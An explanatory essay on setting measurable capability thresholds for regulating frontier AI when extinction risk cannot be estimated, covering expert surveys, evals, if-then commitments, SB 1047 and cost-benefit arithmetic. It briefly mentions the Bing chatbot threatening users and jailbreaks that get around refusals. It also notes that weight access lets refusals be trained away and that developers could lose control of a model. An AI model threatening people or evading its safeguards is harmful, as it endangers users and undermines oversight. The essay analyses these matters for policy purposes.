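# Measurable thresholds for regulating AI when extinction risk cannot be demonstrated

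## Why measure dangerous capabilities instead of the risk of extinction?

A threshold in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is a line that a lawmaker or company sets in advance. When a model crosses it, the developer takes on a new duty, such as guarding the model more closely or holding back its release. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text and other data that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

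Many proposals for such thresholds stem from a fear that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who hold this fear often warn that somebody might use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered disease, or that developers might lose control of an AI system, meaning that they could no longer reliably predict, steer or stop it. In either case, a legislator who wants to act on the fear has to decide what would count as evidence for it.

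### Why nobody can demonstrate the risk

Aviation regulators can set a tolerable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because aircraft have flown and crashed often enough for engineers to know the rate and most of its causes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, compares AI with aviation in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It says such a rate is harder to set for AI because there is little historical data, models may fail in ways nobody has seen, and the harm depends on how people and institutions respond.

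Regulators cannot estimate the risk of human extinction from how often it has happened, because it never has, and if it did, nobody would be left to count it or change the rules. Decades without an AI catastrophe are also weak evidence about the systems that worry people, because those systems are recent or do not exist yet.

That leaves expert judgement, and the experts disagree widely. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled AI researchers since 2016. For its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues and analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. Their median estimate of the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, was 10% and their mean estimate was 18.3%, as the Hungarian news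 site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three wordings of the question, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The political commentator Hanania describes what is apparently the same survey in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He reports that the least worried quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and the most worried quarter answered 25% or more, with some answering 100%.

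*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the previous round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) found that the 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The median therefore doubled between the rounds, but people probably answer such questions in round numbers, which would make 5% to 10% a small step. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%. He thinks the models are unlikely to have reached this figure independently, since their training data probably included the published polls.

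Even the middle of these distributions may be unreliable, and the survey can't support a figure as precise as 18.3%. Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and the group thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation. The group could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

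*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several higher figures that current and former employees of the companies have given in public. Evan Hubinger, who heads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it near 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they cover different periods and conditions.

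Williams's condition also points to a circular problem, because a forecast of catastrophe depends partly on what governments will do about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Some panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before such a catastrophe happened. If an estimate is low because it assumes those rules will be adopted, it cannot be used as an argument against adopting them.

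The panel's estimates also depended on how capable AI becomes. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, describes a similar shift in a pilot study on whether AI could make six years of progress in two within the next few years. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) gave 8%, but forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. These results suggest that much of the dispute about danger is about what AI will be able to do, and people can test what a model can do today.

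### What testers measure instead

A person with no training in biology who wants to turn a pathogen into a weapon is held back largely by the lack of an experienced adviser who can explain why a step failed. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, built a 2024 primer around the hypothesis that an AI model could fill that role and so greatly expand the number of people able to produce such a weapon. Testers can check, before anyone comes to harm, whether an existing model can do this.

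Under the primer's rule, if a model's advice can give the novice a substantial chance of success, the developer may release the model only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone can use to run the model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. This kind of rule is an if-then commitment, whether a company adopts it voluntarily or a regulator imposes it. Part of its appeal is that people can accept it without agreeing about the future. Someone who thinks the capability is imminent expects real protection from the rule, and someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the rule to require little beyond testing.

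The tests are called evals, short for evaluations, and they are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The ideal eval for the novice's adviser would be an experiment. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise, give them basic equipment, textbooks and a search engine, and instruct them to produce and release the weapon. Some participants would also have the model. The model's uplift is how much better people do at the task with it than without it. Nobody can run this experiment, most obviously because a participant who succeeded would have carried out an attack. Testers instead use safer and easier tasks, some as simple as exam questions about biology, and much of a result's value depends on which tasks they choose.

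Capability tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A model may fail only because the testers didn't use the prompts, further training or tools that would have let it succeed. Trying to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a failure without serious elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability. A model may also succeed because its training data contained the test or something similar, in which case a good score may not predict how well it would perform in a real laboratory.

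Safeguards are measures to keep a capable model from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask, try to remove hazardous knowledge from the model, and protect its weights. Of these, only removing knowledge changes what the model is able to do. Users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around refusals, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A model that refuses to help a novice may therefore still exceed the capability threshold.

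Regulators and companies can draw that line in four places:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, above which a model falls under a rule. It requires no test of the model, and more computation has so far gone with more ability, which is why some laws use it. But better methods let developers reach the same ability with less. A small model that could advise the novice might slip under the line while a large and harmless one trips it, so the Frontier Model Forum regards compute as a first filter at best.
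- A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which stronger protections become mandatory, such as "can give a novice a substantial chance of making the weapon". Some authors call it a tripwire.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or a society treats as tolerable. An invented example would be one chance in a million per year that the model contributes to an attack with a thousand deaths. This comes closest to what people care about, and it needs a probability that nobody can yet estimate reliably.
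- A harm threshold is a quantity of deaths, injuries or damage that a law uses to define a catastrophe. It settles how bad the novice's attack would have to be before it counts.

The size of the harm named in a threshold greatly affects how likely forecasters think it is and how closely they agree. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, the experts' median was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered an intermediate threshold of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than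 10% likely to cross it by 2030 under business as usual. According to Kauk, experts and superforecasters have differed about tenfold on existential risk, but they nearly agree on the smallest of these events, so a law aimed at harms of that size has firmer support in expert opinion than one aimed at extinction.

### Can it, would anyone, and could anyone stop it?

The argument that leads from the novice's adviser to a catastrophe contains three claims, and people often run them together. One is that the model can give the advice. Another is that somebody would use it to build and release the weapon. The last is that society would fail to stop them. As a product of probabilities:

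P(catastrophe by this route) = P(the model can help) × P(someone tries, given that it can) × P(society fails to stop them, given that they try)

An eval mostly tests whether the model can help with an attack, which is one of several factors multiplied together to estimate the risk. If sound testing shows that the model can't help, the product is close to zero, whatever one believes about terrorists or hospitals, so a convincing negative result is very informative. If the model can help, the product may still be large or small depending on the other factors, so a positive result leaves the size of the risk open to debate.

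Evidence on whether someone would try has to come largely from outside the model: how many people want such a weapon, what they can afford, and whether they could defeat the safeguards. Developers can study the safeguards by red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to extract the dangerous behaviour. For loss of control, the question is whether the model would do the harmful thing without any person wanting it to. Some evals are meant to measure such tendencies, but a model that has refrained from something a thousand times may still do it the next time. A capability is easier to demonstrate, because a single success is enough if the model hadn't memorised the answer.

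Testing a model can't show whether society would fail to prevent or contain an attack, because that also depends on the police, laboratory suppliers, vaccines and the time available. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds on their own may not account for how people use a system after its release. Extinction risk is even harder to infer from these tests, since an attack that killed a million people would leave more than eight billion alive.

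So a high score on an eval doesn't predict mass death, and the absence of an attack doesn't show that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A duty based on capability addresses the two unmeasured claims through a policy choice. It requires the developer to act on the capability alone, because safeguards are of little use after an attack. That choice is easiest to defend where the harm would be grave and the safeguards cost little by comparison. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, whether any such commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk. How much proof a law should require before imposing the cost is a separate dispute.

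### From a research proposal to the Seoul commitments

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They proposed that developers should run separate evals for whether a model is capable of extreme harm and whether it is inclined to cause it, and base decisions about training, release and security on the results.

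Companies then began to publish safety frameworks, policies that state a developer's capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. Anthropic released its framework in September 2023. The company modelled it loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter measures at each higher level, and promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In December, OpenAI published a framework for rating models from low to critical in four categories of risk, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored critical. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 but, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, planned to decide case by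 case which safeguards each level required. All three companies have since rewritten these documents.

Governments acted at the same time. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and around then the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute. Both institutes made evals of dangerous capabilities a major focus. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

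At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to publish their frameworks in time for a summit in France in February 2025. The commitments were about risks, but each company could choose what kind of threshold to set. The Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds had become the most common kind by the French summit.

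## How much evidence should a law require before it acts?

A legislature that turned promises like the Seoul commitments into law would impose costs on companies and users who never agreed to them, so it would need a reason it could defend in public. The evidence for the gravest risks is thin. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

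Environmental law already addresses this kind of problem through the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some advocates want a stronger version that would forbid an activity until its developers prove it safe. The standard objection to the stronger version is that precaution has dangers of its own. A ban on an AI model might delay a medicine, or leave the people who defend computer networks with worse tools than their attackers. Since nobody could prove in advance that the ban was safe, the strong version, applied consistently, would forbid both releasing the model and banning it. The Rio version avoids this contradiction because it covers only cost-effective measures. But deciding whether a measure is cost-effective requires either an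 estimate of how likely the damage is or a way to do without one.

### Can a law rest on a probability of extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) examine how a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic. This is sometimes possible without past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparably good theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.

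Forecasters are left with their own judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it every time, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the risk of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone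 being able to tell from the scores.

Their conclusion also rests on the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development, and say governments should choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

The statistical part of this argument is strong, but it counts against low estimates as much as high ones. If nobody can tell a risk of 1% from a risk of one in a million, nobody can rule out 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor overreach when they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, since that is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. Their rule also requires only that a policy be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, and such a policy may be far too weak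 if the risk is high.

### Waiting for evidence, or requiring companies to produce it

In September 2024, 17 academics, including Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that the evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Otherwise, a major law might do more harm than good. They saw no solid evidence behind the compute thresholds that the European Union and the US government had chosen. They asked for research on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as internet search. They also proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about which conditions will occur could then still decide how to respond if they do. The academics didn't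 specify how high the standard should be or what kind of result would meet it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring too much evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to share it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could later be used against them in court. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and a run of successes can mislead them about harms that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and those successes were part of the reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

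Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, and point out that five of the 17 academics had ties to technology companies that their paper did not disclose. The paper later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Such ties are a reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't refute it. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because researchers had counted the deaths of smokers by 1965. No such data exist yet for an AI catastrophe, so a request for more research may be sincere.

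In reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which is meant to produce information. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering models, assessing their risks, letting outsiders check the assessment, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

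The camps are closer than their slogans suggest once the two kinds of rule are separated. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues had also asked for more transparency and for reports of harm after release, though they were vague about whether a law should compel either. Many of the same academics published a follow-up in *Science* in 2025. *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, from Bommasani's university institute, Stanford HAI, presented it as a call for policymakers to help build scientific consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

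Process duties have drawbacks too. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure can conflict with the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, although courts are more likely to accept it where the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is light. Test results might qualify, but a company's opinion on how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe probably would not. A developer could also comply with every reporting duty, disclose an alarming result and still release the model, unless a substantive rule prevented it.

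### The California veto and the report that followed

California had this dispute over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies supplying the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Developers would also have needed to be able to turn off models under their control, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Whether the requirements applied depended on how much a model cost to develop and how much computation it used. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mainly required a developer that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, whose contents it could largely choose. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed the amended version 30 to 9, according to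 the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Several of California's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024, five days after the 17 academics published their paper.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected partly to the bill's trigger. He raised the familiar problem that a threshold based on cost and computation can miss small but dangerous models, which might give the public a false sense of security. He added that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. A trigger based on tested capabilities would have addressed much of this objection. Casper and colleagues defend crude triggers for light duties, because a company wrongly covered by a registration rule only has to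 do some unnecessary paperwork. SB 1047 required more than paperwork, so this defence applies to only part of the bill.

Newsom's other objection was about evidence. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science" and informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. A state that acts before a catastrophe has to rely on evidence other than the catastrophe itself, and Newsom did not say which measurements would be enough.

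Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the governor's call for safety protocols with his veto of SB 1047, a bill whose main effect was to require them. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis and said that the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that leading researchers would help the state develop the missing analysis, Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had signed the paper by the 17 academics; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They circulated a draft in March 2025 and revised it after public comment, according to the Office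 of the Governor of California (2025), which announced the final report on 17 June.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, but their report rejected the idea that a government must observe a harm before acting on it. They would also count simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with historical cases as evidence. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They also cite researchers at ExxonMobil, whose projections of global warming were between 63% and 83% accurate, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. In that case, good evidence existed well before the worst of the harm, but outsiders could not see it.

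Both examples are weaker support for AI regulation than they seem. Physicists could predict what a nuclear weapon would do, and climate scientists could project warming, because each had a well-tested theory to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no such theory. The examples do support the narrower claim that a company may know things about its product that the public needs to know, and that someone independent should check what the company says.

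The report's recommendations mostly follow from this narrower claim:

- Developers should publish more about how they test their models and keep them safe.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and give legal cover to outside researchers who test models in good faith.
- Developers should have to report harmful incidents, while users could report them voluntarily.
- Legislators should decide what a threshold is for before choosing what it measures, and should be able to replace the measure as the technology changes.

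Nearly all of these are process duties, and none would by itself stop a company from releasing a model. The authors said they did not know whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks were right, but thought that if those people were right, the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues judged that the evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown even since their March draft. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. California and New York have since enacted laws on the most advanced models.

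### What if-then rules settle, and what they leave open

The paper by the 17 academics and the Carnegie Endowment primer take different approaches to the same idea. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that the academics' proposed blueprint closely resembled if-then commitments. It challenged those who want evidence-based regulation to name the results that would persuade them to act.

Holden Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer presents such commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about timing. As a hypothetical example, suppose tests cost a developer $5 million and the safeguards required after a bad result cost $100 million. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the next model has the capability expects the rule to cost $6 million on average. Someone who puts the chance at 90% expects it to cost $95 million, and thinks most of that money is well spent.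 They can both accept the rule without agreeing on the probability, because the developer pays for the safeguards only if the test result is bad.

But the two of them must still agree on the threshold. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage would count as catastrophic, even in the primer's example of the novice and the weapon. A rule about weapons does little for someone whose main fear is loss of control. Karnofsky also thinks if-then rules suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many smaller incidents.

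They must also agree on the test. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a capability completely, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find any such framework cautious enough. A rule can allow for this with a buffer, so that stronger safeguards become mandatory as a model approaches the threshold. But they would then disagree again over the size of the buffer, because a wide one imposes the expensive duty earlier, perhaps on harmless models, which is what the sceptic wanted to avoid.

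The right width for the buffer depends on which mistake people mind more. If the test raises a false alarm, the developer pays for safeguards it didn't need and users may lose a useful product. If the test misses a real danger, people who had no say bear most of the loss. The conflict is sharpest for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Karnofsky thinks some risks may be serious enough to justify tighter security for a company's private models, but not to justify giving up the benefits of publishing weights.

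Competition makes this harder, because a rule that binds only careful companies may let careless ones take the lead. Karnofsky therefore suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would free a company from its promise if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. The clause would remove the protection just when the more worried party most wanted it.

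People also disagree about who should write the rules. Transformer described three options, in which companies make voluntary promises, governments force companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments write the commitments themselves. SB 1047 took the second approach, which Transformer favoured. It argued that nobody knows enough yet to fix the details in law, but that a legislature that starts work only after a model crosses the threshold might need another two years. Karnofsky expected standards and outside audits to develop before detailed regulation, and thought the law should eventually be stricter than the rules companies would write for themselves.

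### How much must a duty achieve to be worth its cost?

A legislator who cannot get a reliable probability can start from the cost of a proposed duty and work out how much good it would have to do. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, makes the general point that analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty than asking experts for probabilities. Break-even arithmetic is a simple one. If a duty costs C and reduces the probability of a loss L by Δp, its average benefit exceeds its cost when

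Δp × L > C, or equivalently Δp > C / L.

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. A testing requirement that costs $50 million is worth having if it cuts the probability of that catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points. A delay that costs $20 billion would have to cut it by more than 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. The cost and the probability must cover the same period.

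No duty can remove more risk than there is, so the answer also depends on how likely the catastrophe would be without the duty:

| Probability of the catastrophe without the duty | Share of that risk the $50 million testing duty must remove | Share of that risk the $20 billion delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about one eight-hundredth | half |
| 1% | one twentieth | impossible |
| 0.1% | half | impossible |

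Inexpensive duties therefore need much weaker evidence than expensive ones. Two legislators who put the risk at 40% and 1% could both vote for the tests if they thought testing would remove a twentieth of that risk, but they could not both vote for the delay. This is close to what Casper and colleagues say about process and substantive rules, but the arithmetic depends on a rule's cost, not its type, so an expensive process duty would also need strong evidence.

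The calculation also works without an estimate of extinction risk, because a bounded catastrophe is enough to justify the tests. Including extinction makes the calculation less useful. At an invented value of $10 million per life, the death of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the $20 billion delay would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of extinction by one in four million. Nobody could show whether a delay would achieve this. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. With a large enough loss, the same calculation would justify almost any restriction, including ones that contradict each other. A legislator who counts only the bounded loss will demand too little if the danger of extinction is real, but can at least defend the numbers.

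The reduction in risk is the hardest number to defend, because a test prevents nothing unless somebody acts on the result. Suppose the risk is 1%, the test detects the danger half the time, and the response to a warning prevents the catastrophe one time in five. The duty then cuts the probability by 0.1 percentage points, twice the reduction it needs. If the response works only one time in twenty, the reduction is too small. A bad test might even increase the risk by passing a dangerous model, which is a version of Newsom's worry about false security.

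The burden a law would impose is also uncertain. A testing requirement mostly takes staff and computing time. The losses from a delay include whatever people would have done with the model in the meantime, and the effects of innovation are hard to predict.

Averages also don't distinguish mistakes that people can correct from those they can't. A company can release a model next year that it held back this year, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This difference favours caution where a release would be irreversible. But delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

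The calculation also leaves out the value of what people learn from a test, even though a reassuring result may spare them a more expensive precaution. If $50 million of testing had a 1% chance of preventing a needless $20 billion delay, that chance alone would be worth $200 million on average, four times the cost of the tests.

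## How is a feared harm turned into a threshold and a test?

Testing is worth paying for only if the testers look for the right thing and somebody has decided beforehand what a bad result will lead to. The work breaks down into six steps:

1. Describe how an AI model could bring about the feared harm. This description is a threat model.
2. Name the ability that a model would need, which becomes the capability threshold.
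3. Design a limit eval, the hardest and most realistic test of that ability that anyone could in practice run.
4. Design proxy tests, which are cheaper and safer, and which any model with the ability ought to pass.
5. Choose a buffer, so that the developer has to act before a model reaches the threshold.
6. Choose the safeguards that the developer must then have in place.

An error in an early step carries through to the later ones. If the threat model is wrong, even a flawless test will measure an ability that doesn't matter.

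### Which abilities deserve a threshold?

The first companies to publish capability thresholds didn't explain how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a sequel to his Carnegie Endowment primer, proposed five criteria for the choice:

- A plausible threat model connects the ability to a harm. If a developer released the model widely without special safeguards, it would add to the risks that society already faces.
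- The safeguards could be hard to build. If a cheap measure would remove most of the risk, developers should take it as soon as the risk seems plausible, and nobody needs a threshold.
- The potential damage is very high.
- The description of the ability is precise enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- A model might gain the ability fairly soon.

On damage, Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of costing it more than $10 billion. With illustrative likelihoods of 1% and 10%, the average loss would be $1 billion in either case. For scale, the 2017 NotPetya ransomware attack did an estimated $10 billion in damage, and covid-19 cost the world trillions.

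The damage also has to stay high after people have reacted to the first incidents. Fraud might not meet this condition. Banks would probably respond to an early wave of AI-assisted fraud by spending more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, and could cut the losses before they became catastrophic.

To judge what AI might soon be able to do, Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that some human experts already have, and imagined a model that works through a computer as a remote employee does. This makes the list testable, because experts can show what success looks like, but it leaves out many of the superhuman abilities that people who fear extinction have in mind.

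The damage estimates behind the list were rough. Karnofsky made them with collaborators after talking to company staff, government institutes and specialists, and none of the threat models had yet led to an in-depth public report. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her, which matters because the list could affect how much those companies spend on safeguards.

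His six candidates, with the kind of test he has in mind for each, are:

| Ability | Why it might deserve a threshold | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could carry out an attack | Novices use the model in safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Helping several moderately resourced state weapons programmes match a top expert team of 2023 | More states could secretly develop weapons that do more damage than natural pandemics | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally take top experts |
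| Raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the leading intelligence services | Attackers could disable power and water plants or steal secrets on a large scale | Professionals use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it, then report the flaws |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Attackers might find flaws faster than defenders can fix them | Researchers who look for such flaws see whether the model raises their rate of discovery |
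| Making professional persuasion much cheaper for each person persuaded | Some groups could manipulate elections | Persuasion experts build a campaign around the model and compare it with traditional methods in a randomised trial |
| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or otherwise greatly speeding up AI progress | Other dangers could appear faster than people can prepare for them | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress |

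The case for some of these candidates is stronger than for others. For the weapons abilities, a pandemic shows clearly how large the damage could be, but Karnofsky thinks the argument is probably weaker for the two hacking abilities. Many years pass without an attack like NotPetya, and a model that finds software flaws also helps the people who repair them. For persuasion, even the right safeguard is uncertain. If companies forbid political uses, anyone willing to break the rule gains an advantage, so it might be safer to let everybody use the model.

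Of the abilities on the list, automated AI research is the most closely tied to the fear of extinction. In 2024 a leading company had at most a few hundred people working on its most advanced models. A model that could do their jobs might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. AI could then improve so quickly that developers lost control of it. Karnofsky calls the resulting dangers "speculative and highly debatable", and no past event shows how much damage they would do. A legislator who wanted a threshold aimed at extinction could measure this ability, but would have less evidence of how it leads to harm than for any other ability on the list.

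### From the ideal experiment to exam questions

In 2024, Google's safety framework used the phrase "significantly enabling a non-expert", and OpenAI's used "meaningfully improved assistance". Two testers could run the same trial and disagree about whether a model met either description. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives example criteria for a novice advised by an AI: a college education, no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a better than 10% chance of success. Other criteria are possible, but these specify whom to recruit, how long to run the trial and what result would count as crossing the threshold.

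The closest substitute for the ideal experiment with a real weapon is a laboratory trial with harmless materials. Researchers choose tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work, give one of two groups of novices access to the model, and compare how far each group gets. A demanding trial like this would be a limit eval. Such trials are slow and expensive, and in 2024 most testers used easier tests.

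Researchers can also replace the model with a human expert and let only some novices message the expert while they work. Such a trial shows where novices get stuck and whether good advice gets them past the problem, though it doesn't measure any AI model. If the expert made no difference, the threat model would be in doubt. If the expert helped, testers could turn the messages into quick automated questions, for example by asking a model to diagnose a problem from a novice's photograph and comparing its answer with the expert's.

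The cheapest tests are sets of questions about chemistry and biology, which a computer can mark. Because the questions are easier than the task people fear, a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the whole process, provided the testers made a serious effort to draw out its best performance. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model could do this, because someone who can answer exam questions may still be a poor adviser in a laboratory.

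As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and testers need harder ones to learn anything more. The limit eval is the last of these. A model that passes it might still be unable to cause the harm in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model can cause the harm, and pay for the safeguards.

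This reasoning works only if any model capable of the dangerous task would also pass the easy test. Karnofsky notes that a model could help a terrorist choose a better overall strategy without giving any advice on laboratory work, and that specialised biological design tools might contribute in other ways. A question set about laboratory problems could miss both. Testers would need a separate threat model for each route, and a low score on one test would be no evidence about the other routes.

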